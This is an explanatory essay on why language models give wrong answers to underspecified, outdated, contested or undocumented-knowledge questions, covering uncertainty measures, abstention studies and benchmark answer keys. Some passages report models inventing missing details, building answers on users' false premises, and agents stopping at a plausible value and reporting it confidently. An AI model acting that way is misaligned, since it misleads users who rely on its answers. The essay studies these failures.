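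In one test, models had to choose the caption that correctly described what an object was not. People got every item right and guessing would score 25%, but GPT-4o scored 22.2% and OpenAI's o1 scored 64.7%. Both scored over 90% on spatial relations. These models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. Kamath and colleagues' comparison of 32 versions of an open model, which differed in size and amount of training data, is more informative. Larger versions were hardly better at negation and no better at judging before and after, although they were better at counting.

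### Stating a rule and applying it

Textbooks state rules but record few of the small judgments people make when applying them. A model may therefore be much better at stating a rule than at using it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa et al., 2025) tested for this gap. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked, it acknowledged that the words didn't rhyme.

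They define a keystone as a minimal set of questions about a concept that a person can answer correctly only if they interpret the concept correctly. A keystone can be short because people's mistakes are consistent. For example, someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will give that pattern when defining a haiku and follow it when writing one. But a model may misunderstand a concept in ways that no person does. It can then answer the keystone questions correctly despite its misunderstanding, so passing an exam designed for people no longer shows that the model understands the concept.

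Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it then had to use it in three ways:

| Task | Reported failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example of the concept | 0.55 | About 27% |
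| Write an example that meets given conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit a text so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The first rate is twice the actual share of errors, because Mancoridis and colleagues scaled the results on yes-or-no questions so that guessing would score 1.

They also asked models to judge their own examples. With the same doubling removed, GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and o3-mini less than 2%, with an average of 11%. These rates suggest that some models have inconsistent versions of a concept rather than one mistaken version.

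The study's main weakness is that it has no human comparison group. Mancoridis and colleagues argue from examples that people who understood a concept wouldn't make these mistakes, but many students can recite a definition they can't apply. The researchers partly address this by also requiring several correct yes-or-no answers before crediting a model with understanding, and performance on further questions improved only modestly. Some of the literary tasks also depend on rhyme and syllables, which a model has to infer from spelling. The models are now old, so the exact rates probably no longer hold.

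The study's results fit the explanation that the gap arises because judgments aren't written down, but they don't show that it is correct. They also show why a correct definition is weak evidence that what follows is correct. A chatbot might correctly state that a replacement nurse needs the same qualifications as the absent one, then recommend somebody who lacks them. A reader who checked only the rule would trust the recommendation.

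### How a default replaces a missing detail

Most questions leave something out because the person asking takes it for granted. Suppose a tenant in England writes to a chatbot on 1 March: "I have to give notice by 05/04. How many days do I have left?" In England, 05/04 means 5 April, but in the United States it means 4 May.

The message doesn't mention a country, so the model's answer depends on how likely it finds each reading. If $q$ is the question, $a$ an answer and $c$ the unstated context, then

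$$p(a\mid q) = \sum_c p(c\mid q)\; p(a\mid q,c)$$

Suppose the model gives the American reading a probability of 70%, because more of the training text uses that format, and counts the days correctly under both readings. It then gives "64 days" a 70% probability and "35 days" 30%. If the software picks the most likely answer, the reply is "You have 64 days left." The tenant has only 35 and could miss the deadline by four weeks.

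The counting is correct, but it assumes that the tenant meant 4 May. The reply gives only a number of days, so the tenant can't see that assumption. The probabilities are invented, and a real model might use clues such as British spelling or an earlier mention of Leeds. Without such clues, better arithmetic wouldn't help. The statistical theory leaves this kind of hidden context out of its definition of an error.

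These errors also affect some users more than others. If 70% of the people who ask are American, a model that assumes every user is American will be right 70% of the time but wrong for every English tenant. A wrong default repeatedly affects the same group of users, whereas wrong birthdays are scattered across obscure people.

Customs work the same way. Whether to tip, when to arrive for dinner and how to address a teacher vary from place to place, and people rarely mention their own custom when they ask for advice. A model probably defaults to the customs of the places that produce the most text. Text from more places could help, because one culture may describe what another takes for granted, but it won't supply what everybody leaves out. When Kamath and colleagues tested a model whose training data included captions translated from other languages, it did worse than the original model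 on three of the four skills they measured and slightly better on the fourth, negation.

*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) notes that people who represent themselves in court may describe their case in everyday terms or rely on popular misconceptions about the law. It argues that a model given few facts is likely to hallucinate if it doesn't decline to answer. It considers the most worrying, and probably most common, outcome to be that the model accepts the user's mistaken legal premise and builds its answer on it. The paper doesn't measure how often this happens, but the mechanism is plausible.

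A strong default can even override a detail that the user supplied. *Large language models and scientific discourse* (2026) calls this "overshadowing", where one answer so dominates existing text that models miss a small change in the question that makes the answer nonsensical. In the Monty Hall problem, for example, a contestant picks one of three closed doors, hoping to find a car. The host opens another door to reveal a goat, and the contestant does better by switching to the remaining door. If the doors were glass and the contestant had already picked the one with the car, switching would be absurd, but a model that had learned the usual advice might still recommend it.

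### Questions that assume something false

A user can also supply a wrong detail without noticing. *MultiHoax* (2025) quotes a Reddit question about how power plants store electric current, which they don't do. Text does little to help a model reject such a premise, because writers seldom deny things nobody has claimed. Kamath and colleagues point out that nobody captions a photo of a dog and a cat with "there are no parrots". For the same reason, no web page states that a company somebody has just made up doesn't exist.

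Evidence on how well models handle false premises is mixed. *MultiHoax* reports that recent models easily handle simple ones, and it argues for subtler tests. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) compared 500 questions that rest on a false assumption with 500 that don't, all from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The models answered both sets equally fluently. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was also asked directly whether the premises were sound, and it gave an average score of 0.93 for the sound questions and 0.84 for the others. The false-assumption questions are harder than most test items because the people who asked them believed what they wrote.

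Training makes a large difference. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) found that a language model that runs on the user's own device confidently invented answers to 69.1% of 110 questions with false premises, such as questions about things that don't exist. The rate was 26.4% for a comparable model from Google's Gemma family and 12.7% for one from Meta's Llama family. In *Judge Before Answer*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) found that models that process images also struggled with false premises, but improved significantly after training to recognize them. A model may therefore learn to question a premise even when no text contradicts it.

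### Undocumented knowledge at work

Companies depend on facts that employees pick up in their first weeks and never see written down. *Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents, which are language models connected to software tools, could work out such facts from a company's records. The test used a fictional financial technology company with 250 customers, 3,000 support tickets and 3,506 recorded calls.

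One question is what service credit, a discount for poor service, the company owes a customer called Dovewood Analytics. The credit field in the contract record contains a zero, but at the end of a recorded call, a salesperson promised a credit that was "not in the contract paperwork yet". The customer would get five percentage points for each month of the contract in which it had opened an urgent support ticket, up to 15, starting from the first such month. An agent that checks only the contract record, the obvious place to look, will report that the company owes nothing.

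Dovewood had opened urgent tickets in December 2023 and in March, May and September 2024. Four months at five points each make 20, so the maximum applies. The contract ended in September 2024, so the correct answer is a credit of 15% for ten months, starting in December 2023. The answer of zero accurately reflects the record but is wrong about what the company owes.

Gruenbaum and colleagues asked six models eight questions of this sort. They ran each model in two programs, one of which let it write and run code, and asked every question three times in each program.

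| Model | Correct without code (of 24) | Correct with code (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 18 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | 0 |

The top four models had little trouble when the question or a company document stated every rule. Using code, they answered 22 to 25 of the 27 such questions correctly. They therefore have less difficulty calculating than knowing which record the company relies on.

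On two of the eight questions, the agents were right in only 1 of 72 attempts. For one of these questions, the files contain several rounds of a renewal proposal, and only one offer was still valid on the day the customer signed. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra never declined to answer these two questions, and they searched less on them than on the other six. Gruenbaum and colleagues think the agents found a plausible value and stopped looking. This explanation fits the pattern, but nobody can confirm it because the stored results don't include the wrong answers.

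The researchers work for the company that develops the benchmark. They tested agents on only one artificial company and didn't measure how well people would do. They wrote each promise or explanation into a call otherwise about something else, which may make it harder to find than in real conversations. But the test is easier than ordinary work in one way, because the evidence for every answer is somewhere in the data.

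### Why more text does not fill the gap

A larger training set helps a model learn a rare stable fact. If one web page in a billion gives an obscure person's birthday, a random collection of a billion pages has a 63% chance of including at least one such page, and a collection of five billion has a 99% chance. If no page describes the ward's arrangement, the chance is zero however large the collection. A larger collection would, however, contain more rotas from other hospitals, which could make an invented rota more convincing.

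Getting people to write down what they normally leave out does help. Kamath and colleagues had people caption the same 100 photos under different instructions. With the instructions from a widely used dataset, people mentioned what was absent in 2% of captions and what came before or after in 2%. When they were explicitly asked for these details, the shares rose to 52% and 44%. Requiring longer captions only produced more of what people already tended to mention, so whoever collects the text has to know what is missing.

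Models can do some of this collecting themselves. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) proposes having a model study experts' decisions and put the underlying knowledge into words, since experts often can't explain their own reasoning. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (2025), an agent questioned the employees of simulated companies to reconstruct descriptions of database tables. Its recall was 94.9%, and it often recovered a full description without contacting the employee who was its original source. Real employees may be less forthcoming because, as Collins points out, some people keep secrets and others don't realize what a newcomer needs to know.

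## Why a model's own uncertainty does not flag these errors

Developers can try to catch hallucinations by measuring how uncertain the model is about an answer. When the uncertainty is high, the software can withhold the answer, add a caution or start a search. This works moderately well on stable facts, but much worse when an answer is outdated or disputed, or depends on something the user left out.

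### Four ways to measure uncertainty

Researchers mostly rely on four kinds of measurement:

- **Token probabilities.** Software averages the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens in its answer, and a low average suggests doubt.
- **Stated confidence.** The software asks the model how sure it is, either beforehand ("Can you correctly answer this question?") or afterwards ("Is this answer true?").
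- **Probes.** Classifiers of the kind described earlier, trained on questions with known answers, use a model's internal activations to predict whether an answer is wrong.
- **Semantic entropy.** The software asks the same question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing and measures how widely they spread over the groups.

The grouping step corrects a flaw in raw probabilities. "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" are the same answer, but a model that is sure of the fact may divide its probability between them and look undecided. If $p_i$ is the share of answers in group $i$, the entropy is

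$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is zero when every answer falls into one group. With $K$ groups, it is highest when the answers are spread evenly, at $\ln K$ nats, the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms.

### A birthday, a minister and a disputed policy

Suppose a model answers three questions many times over, with these invented shares:

| Question | The model's answers | Entropy in nats |
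|---|---|---|
| When is this obscure person's birthday? | Each of 365 dates equally often | 5.90 |
| Who is the finance minister? | Former minister 90%, successor 10% | 0.33 |
| Is rent control fair? | Yes 50%, no 50% | 0.69 |

In the earlier example, a minister had nine years of press coverage and the successor had one, so the model names the former minister 90% of the time, which gives an entropy of 0.33. Software that flags every answer with an entropy above 0.5 will catch the invented birthday but miss the outdated answer about the minister. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would catch both, but it would also flag every correct answer that the model gives 90% of the time, because the entropy formula uses only the share of each answer, regardless of which one is right.

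The rent-control question has twice the entropy of the outdated answer, so the model seems to know less about rent control. But a model might split evenly between the two sides because its training text covered both well. A caution such as "I don't know much about this" would then mislead the reader. If the training text had covered only one side, the entropy would be near zero and the answer would look reliable.

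In practice, software estimates entropy from a small number of samples. With ten, the estimate can't exceed $\ln 10$, or 2.30. The estimate for the birthday will usually reach that limit, since ten random dates are all different 88% of the time. All ten samples will give the former minister's name 35% of the time ($0.9^{10}$), and the estimate will then be zero.

Post-training can hide even more of a model's uncertainty. Raising the probabilities to the power 3, one of the illustrative values used above for raters' preference for typical text, takes the former minister from 90% to 99.9% and lowers the entropy to 0.01. A power of 5 turns a 60/40 split on a contested question into 88/12, with an entropy of 0.36. By that measure, a live dispute looks almost the same as the outdated name did before sharpening.

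The paper *Position* argues that current uncertainty methods are really clustering algorithms. They measure how consistent a model's answers are, so they miss errors that the model repeats every time, such as naming the former minister.

### Separating ignorance from ambiguity

The rent-control case would cause less trouble if software could separate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the question. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, give both an exact definition. They assume that each question has a true distribution over answers, $p^*$, which puts everything on one answer if only that answer is correct. The total uncertainty then has two parts:

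$$-\sum_i p^*_i \ln p_i \;=\; \underbrace{H(p^*)}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_i p^*_i \ln \frac{p^*_i}{p_i}}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The epistemic part measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one. Applied to the three questions, and treating an even split as the right account of the rent-control debate, the definition gives:

| Question | Entropy of the model's answers | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
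|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday | 5.90 | 0 | 5.90 |
| Finance minister | 0.33 | 0 | 2.30 |
| Rent control | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

Entropy matches the epistemic part for the birthday but puts the other two questions in the wrong order.

A proof by Tomov and colleagues helps explain why entropy still does well on trivia. When only one answer is correct, high entropy means the model gives little probability to any answer, including the correct one, which guarantees high epistemic uncertainty. Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee, which depends on how well the model does on average. Suppose a model puts at least 90% of its probability on one answer to every question in a test. If its average loss (the average of $-\ln$ of the probability it gives to the correct answer) is 0.23, their bound implies that at least 90% of those confident answers are right. If every question concerns a recently replaced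 minister, the average loss is 2.30 and the guaranteed share falls to zero. Entropy's good results on trivia therefore don't show that it will work on facts that have just changed.

When a question can have several correct answers, even high entropy doesn't guarantee that the model lacks knowledge. A model that splits its probability evenly between two answers might know that both are correct, or it might not know which one is. The distribution is the same in both cases, so no calculation on it can tell them apart.

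To test this, Tomov and colleagues used about 3,000 questions, most of them with several correct answers, such as "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" (heat, fuel or oxygen). They estimated $p^*$ by counting how often Wikipedia mentions each answer together with the question's keywords. They then scored each method by how often it ranked pairs of questions correctly by epistemic uncertainty, where 0.5 is chance. These are the scores for the post-trained version of Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google:

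| Method | One correct answer (TriviaQA) | Several answers (MAQA) | Several answers (AmbigQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Probe (small neural network) | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The five other models they tested showed the same collapse. On the most ambiguous questions, many methods did worse than chance.

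The method in the last row of the table compares different models to try to isolate epistemic uncertainty. It takes the entropy of the models' averaged answers and subtracts the average of each model's own entropy. If three models are each certain of a different answer, the result is the maximum, $\ln 3$, even if all three answers are right. The method fails in the opposite way on outdated facts. If three models have learned from similar text and each names the former minister 90% of the time, the result is zero.

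Using Wikipedia counts as the true distribution is reasonable for the fire triangle, but not for a changing fact. If 90% of mentions name the former minister, then $p^*$ is also 90/10, and the outdated model has an epistemic uncertainty of zero. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) takes the true distribution for two of its datasets from how people labeled the same item. These labels suit subjective questions better than Wikipedia counts do, but they require several people to judge every item.

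Underspecified questions are easier in principle, because adding the missing detail shows how much of the spread in answers came from its absence. In the tenant's question about 05/04, the 70/30 split between 64 and 35 days has an entropy of 0.61. If the software adds "in England" and the model then always answers 35 days, the whole 0.61 came from the missing country. This only works if the software adds the right detail and the model's answers varied in the first place. *MAQA* (2024), which introduced one of the two sets of questions, found that uncertainty methods lost less accuracy on ambiguously worded questions than on questions with several answers. It suggests that most ambiguously worded questions still call for a single answer. If a model settles on the same reading each time, its answers don't reveal the ambiguity.

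### Calibration, discrimination and the cost of abstention

Many studies report that language models are well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches the share of answers they get right. But a well-calibrated model may still be unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, an ability called discrimination. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding errors. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) explains that psychologists also distinguish calibration from discrimination when they study how well people judge their own knowledge.

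The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Yona and colleagues found that published values on realistic factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and tasks. GPT-4o-mini scored between 0.68 and 0.72 on biographies, which contain many rare facts.

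They ran a simulation to show how many correct answers a model with such scores must withhold to reduce its errors. It used 25,000 artificial answers, 25% of them wrong, with almost perfect calibration and an AUROC of 0.71. To cut the errors from 25% to 5% of all questions, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. Out of 100 questions, it would answer 36 correctly and 5 wrongly, and decline the other 59. About one in eight of the answers it gave would still be wrong. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would withhold about 28% of its correct answers, and this share drops below 5% only when the AUROC reaches 0.95.

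The simulation assumes how confidence is distributed, so a real model with the same AUROC could lose more or fewer correct answers. Yona and colleagues exclude ambiguous questions and contested claims, and their estimate covers questions where errors tend to have somewhat lower confidence. But an outdated answer may have very high confidence. On the simulation's original scale, a threshold strict enough to reject an answer with a score of 0.9 would also reject 83% of the correct answers.

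Good overall calibration can conceal overconfidence about facts that have changed. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers with 90% confidence and 900 are right, so it is perfectly calibrated at that level. If the 100 wrong answers are all of its answers about jobs that recently changed holders, the model is 90% confident on that subject and always wrong. On contested questions, neither calibration nor accuracy can be measured until somebody decides which answer counts as correct.

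Faithful uncertainty, which means wording an answer to match the model's internal confidence, does not flag these errors either. Yona and colleagues define a model's internal confidence in an answer as the share of repeated answers that do not contradict it. If a model names the former finance minister nine times out of ten, its confidence in that answer is 0.9, so "The finance minister is X" is fairly faithful even though it is wrong. They call such confident errors "honest mistakes" and say that only more knowledge can fix them.

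### Whether a question should be answered at all

A model's confidence in its answer is also a poor guide to whether the question has an answer. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* tested five open models on three groups of questions: answerable ones the model got right, answerable ones it got wrong, and unanswerable ones. Classifiers trained on the models' token probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.84, but answerable from unanswerable questions with only 0.54 to 0.67. The models were about as confident when they answered an unanswerable question as when they got an answerable one wrong.

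Probes of the models' activations did far better at spotting unanswerable questions, scoring 0.97 to 0.99. But a simple word-counting program that used only the question's text scored 0.87, because the answerable and unanswerable questions came from different sources and used different vocabulary. On Reddit questions with and without false premises, where the vocabulary is similar, the word-counting program dropped to 0.59 and comparable probes dropped to 0.69 to 0.73. Token probabilities scored 0.50 to 0.58, close to guessing.

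When a model was told to check the premise of each question, it challenged sound and false premises alike because it couldn't tell them apart. When a probe decided which questions should get the instruction, the share of challenges that were justified tripled. The probes therefore detect useful information that the model does not act on by default.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested what models actually do with a wider range of such questions. They combined 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions and sorted them into six types:

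| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Answer unknown | A question without a documented, commonly agreed answer |
| False premise | In which round did Djokovic lose at the 2022 Australian Open? |
| Stale | Who won the latest Spiel des Jahres? |
| Subjective | Is coriander pleasant? |
| Underspecified context | How much medicine does a dog need at 5 mg per kilogram, if its weight is missing? |
| Underspecified intent | How many days are left until 05/04? |

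A model could abstain without refusing outright by expressing uncertainty, adding caveats or pointing out what was wrong with the question. Models handled questions with unknown answers well and struggled with the other five types. Results ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost zero on medical cases with missing details. Increasing Llama 3.1 from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference. On questions whose answers had changed since training, models with higher accuracy tended to abstain less.

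Reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem before answering, reduced abstention by 24% on average when Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects the training had targeted. The reasoning models often made up the missing information. Their written reasoning contained more expressions of doubt, but these were usually missing from the final answer.

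Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding a model for correct final answers teaches it to commit to an answer. Their tests of Tülu 3, an open model with a published version from each training stage, support this. The model got better at abstaining on most types of question during the earlier stages of post-training, then got worse after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On questions with missing context, abstention had already dropped sharply during fine-tuning on example responses, perhaps because those examples rarely included such questions.

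These results come from models released in 2024 and early 2025, and the 24% figure comes from only two pairs. A small language model graded the answers and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. GPT-5-mini, a newer reasoning model, declined most of the SimpleQA questions in tests by Kalai and colleagues, so reasoning training doesn't necessarily stop a model from abstaining. But those questions were about obscure, stable facts, and a model that declines them may still fail to notice that a question leaves out the country or contains a false premise. In *AbstentionBench*, a prompt describing when to abstain also improved results for both reasoning and ordinary models.

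### Confident errors and the search for a truth signal

A model's internal activations might contain a sign that something is wrong even when its answers show no doubt. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked for errors that a model makes with high certainty although it has the right answer. They selected trivia questions that a model reliably answered correctly when asked directly, asked them again with harmless changes to the prompt, and collected the wrong answers. The rates of these confident errors ranged from 9% to 43%.

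Simhi and colleagues checked that the models had the right answers by adjusting the models' internal activations in a direction that favors correct answers. This reduced errors by up to 22% on questions they had judged the model knew the answer to, compared with less than 8% on other questions. Some existing methods for reducing hallucination did well on average but failed on the confident errors. Probes trained on those errors did 1% to 5% better than the general methods.

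Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, suggest why probes struggle. Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago", so a model may say that he was born there. It retrieves "Chicago" through the same internal steps it would use to answer correctly where he lived or studied. For someone obscure, the model has no such association and produces a plausible city from the wording of the question.

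One study gave two open models 12,293 prompts about people and other subjects, then blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the answer. It classed an error as driven by an association if the block changed the output more than it did for the average correct answer. On Llama 3 8B, the best probe separated association errors from correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.69, compared with 0.93 for other errors. Using the probability of the answer instead gave an AUROC of 0.49 for association errors and 0.86 for the others. When trained to refuse, the model learned to decline only 33% of the questions behind association errors, compared with 82% of those behind other errors.

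Association errors were also more common for popular subjects, where readers might feel safest trusting the answers. They made up 1% of all answers about the least popular subjects, judged by Wikipedia page views, and 14% of all answers about the most popular, where they accounted for about three in ten errors.

Cheang and colleagues didn't test outdated facts, but an outdated answer probably belongs with the association errors, since thousands of sentences link the former minister's name to the office. The results of Elbadry and colleagues partly fit this expectation, because uncertainty gave almost no sign that a fact had changed, although probes did detect changes. Cheang and colleagues used probes to test whether an answer was correct, while Elbadry and colleagues used them to test whether a fact had changed, which a probe can do well by recognizing the kind of post that often changes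 hands.

Other researchers are more hopeful about finding a general signal of truth. As Yona and colleagues summarize the argument, learning to predict text well should lead a model to represent which statements are true, so the weakness may lie in today's truth probes. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) partly supports this view, finding that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but do not say so in their answers. Yona and colleagues doubt that one signal could cover the long tail of rare facts, and point out that truth probes often fail on material unlike their training data.

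A truth probe could plausibly catch errors on trivia that a model has learned but fails to produce. It is less useful for the other kinds of knowledge. If a minister took office after the training text ended, the weights can't contain the name, and even a perfect probe of what they do contain might mark the former minister as true. The weights also lack the ward's sick-leave arrangement. To train a truth probe on rent control, researchers would have to choose a side before labelling the examples. A more realistic goal is to detect whether a question's answer may have changed, whether informed people dispute it, or whether the question lacks a necessary detail. Probes have succeeded on changed facts and false premises, which suggests that models contain some of that information.

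## Why these errors are hard to test for

When a model's confidence doesn't indicate that an answer is outdated or one-sided, people have to find the error by other means. Researchers mostly use benchmarks, which are sets of questions with an answer key. The key makes it easy to score thousands of replies, but everyone has to accept its answers, and they have to still be right at the next test. Only stable facts reliably meet both conditions, so the leading factual benchmarks consist almost entirely of questions about them.

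### What the leading benchmarks leave out

SimpleQA includes only questions that have one indisputable answer that does not change over time. The question writers also had to remove ambiguity. They could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and "at a law firm" are both true, but they could ask in which city. SimpleQA Verified, a revised set of 1,000 questions from Google researchers, keeps the same restriction.

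*HalluLens* has similar rules. For one of its tests, a language model writes 5,000 questions from Wikipedia pages. Each question has to be objective, the page alone has to answer it, and the answer can only be a word or phrase. Between them, the benchmarks' rules exclude every kind of question that causes the trouble:

| Kind of question | Rule that excludes it |
|---|---|
| Changing fact | The answer must not change |
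| Contested question | The answer must be indisputable |
| Subjective question | The question must be objective |
| Underspecified question | The question must make sense without further context |
| Implicit knowledge | A published page must contain the answer |

*HalluLens* judges hallucination against the training data, so it argues that FreshQA and other tests of current knowledge can't serve as hallucination benchmarks. By the same standard, a model that takes a side on a controversial question is not hallucinating if something in its training data supports that side.

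Such rules are useful because two graders will mark "Chicago" the same way, and a score from 2024 is still comparable with one from 2026. A SimpleQA score measures how many obscure stable facts a model can recall and, if the tester counts refusals separately, how often it declines instead of guessing. In the February 2026 tests by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5 answered about half of the questions correctly under ordinary grading. That figure doesn't measure how often GPT-5 names a former minister as the current one, and a later model could make that error just as often even if it scored 100%.

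Even on stable facts, a good result on one test may not carry over to another. *HalluLens* also asked 13 models about things that do not exist, such as an invented animal and an invented brand of printer. GPT-4o scored best on the Wikipedia questions, answering 52.6% correctly, but it treated 42.3% of the invented things as real. Llama 3.1 405B answered 31.6% of the Wikipedia questions correctly and treated 6.9% of the invented things as real. These rates are old, since the models date from 2024, but the contrast is a reason not to treat a trivia score as a general measure of reliability.

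### Answer keys that go out of date

When a benchmark includes changing facts, its answer key goes out of date. Suppose 10% of the correct answers change each year and none change back. After two years, only $0.9^2 = 81\%$ of the key is still right. A model that knows every current answer would then score 81%, while one that knows only the answers from the day the key was written would score 100%.

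| Date of the model's knowledge | Score against the two-year-old key | Answers that are right today |
|---|---|---|
| Same day as the key | 100% | 81% |
| One year later | 90% | 90% |
| Today | 81% | 100% |

The benchmark ranks the three models in reverse, with the most outdated first and the up-to-date one last. Penalties for wrong answers, which Kalai and colleagues propose to discourage guessing, widen the gap. With a confidence target of 0.75, each wrong answer loses 3 points, so the up-to-date model scores $0.81 - 3 \times 0.19 = 0.24$ points per question, while the most outdated model still scores the full point.

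Facts change at different speeds, so the overall error rate of a test's answer key can hide a much higher error rate on the questions whose answers change. If half of the answers never change and the other half change at 20% a year, 10% of the key becomes wrong in the first year, the same as if every answer changed at 10% a year. After ten years, 45% of the whole key is wrong, compared with 65% if every answer had changed at 10% a year. But among the questions whose answers change, 89% of the key's answers are wrong.

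*When Benchmarks Age* examined five popular factual benchmarks and eight models released in different years. Its software looked up current answers and compared them with the benchmarks' answer keys. A considerable share of the questions had outdated answers, which made the models' scores unreliable. Automatic lookup can also return an old page or misread a new one, so a person would still have to check individual corrections.

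Keeping an answer key current takes a lot of work. If 10% of the answers change each year, about 1% go out of date every five weeks. To keep the error below 1%, the maintainers of a 1,000-question benchmark would have to check every answer more than ten times a year, making roughly 10,500 checks to find about 100 changes. They could save effort by checking fast-changing questions more often than the rest, but someone who has held a post for a decade can still be replaced overnight.

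Frequent updates to the answer key also make results harder to compare. If one model scores 70% in March and another scores 75% in October, the difference may come from changes to the key. Testers can rerun the older model and score it against the new key, if its developer still offers the model, or they can save every dated version of the key.

Writing new questions does not keep a test's answers up to date. *HalluLens* generates a fresh set of questions for each test so models can't memorize the answers. Scores for the same model varied little between sets, with an average standard deviation below 1.01 percentage points, and 2.8% of the generated answers were wrong in a sample the researchers checked. But the questions come from a collection of Wikipedia pages published in 2023, so a question written today may still have an answer from that year.

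### Scoring a divided opinion

Researchers often make the answer key for a contested question by asking several people and using the majority's answer. Suppose 55% of economists think a particular rent law will reduce the supply of housing and 45% think it will not. A model that always says the law will reduce supply scores 100% against the majority answer, while a model that accurately describes the split may get no credit if the grader expects a plain yes or no.

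The label may not even match the majority. If researchers pick three economists at random, the chance that at least two of them hold the 55% view is

$$0.55^3 + 3 \times 0.55^2 \times 0.45 = 0.575$$

On many questions with the same split, about 43% of the labels would therefore record the minority view as the correct answer.

The Brier score, which weather forecasters use, handles a split better. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. To apply it to a divided opinion, pick one economist at random and treat that person's answer as the outcome. If a share $q$ of economists say yes and the model states a probability $p$, the expected score is

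$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The first term on the right is the penalty for misreporting the split. The second comes from the disagreement itself, and no answer can reduce it. With $q = 0.55$, a model that asserts the majority view with certainty has an expected score of $0.2025 + 0.2475 = 0.45$, compared with 0.2475 for a model that reports the split exactly.

The Brier score penalizes false certainty, but on this question it barely distinguishes careful reporting from an automatic "opinions are evenly divided". A model that always answers 50% scores 0.25, only 0.0025 worse than the exact answer. The gap grows as experts agree more. If 90% of them agree, the automatic answer still scores 0.25, but the exact answer scores 0.09. A test therefore needs questions on which experts nearly agree as well as ones on which they are evenly split, or it will reward a model that reports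 an even split even where experts mostly agree.

Test designers also have to decide whose opinions count. If 55% of economists expect the law to reduce supply but only 30% of the public do, an answer of 55% is exact for economists and 25 points too high for the public. A good Brier score shows only that a model describes current opinion accurately, and that opinion may be wrong, even among experts.

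Confidence targets, which tell a model to answer only if it is likely enough to be correct, work poorly for subjective questions. "Is rent control fair?" has no agreed answer, so the probability of being correct has no clear meaning. A tester could use the share of people who agree instead, but if 55% agreed and the target were 75%, the model would have to write "I don't know" even if it knew exactly how opinion divides. Asking "What share of economists in this survey agreed?" makes the target usable because that question has a correct answer. But it only tests whether the model knows the survey result, and a model that recalls it perfectly may still give a one-sided reply when a tenant asks whether rent control is fair.

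### When a model grades the answers

A simple program can mark multiple-choice questions, but not longer replies. Human graders are slow and expensive, so researchers often use another language model instead. If the answer key is good, the grader only has to recognize that "Au" and "the symbol is Au" are the same answer. Without a key, it has to rely on its own knowledge, which it probably learned from much the same text as the model it grades.

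Suppose a chatbot gives outdated answers to 20 out of 100 questions, and the grader has the same outdated answer to 15 of them. The grader marks those 15 as correct, so the chatbot scores 95% instead of 80%. A second chatbot that gives current answers to all 100 questions is marked wrong on those 15 and scores 85%. The better chatbot gets the lower score, as it would with an outdated answer key, but nobody can spot this problem by checking the date on a file.

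Shared defaults have the same effect. A grader that also reads 05/04 as 4 May will approve the reply that tells an English tenant there are 64 days left. A grader that has learned to prefer typical text may also rate the most familiar side of a debate as better. Jiang and colleagues found in *Artificial Hivemind* that model graders' scores matched human ratings less well when people differed in which replies they preferred.

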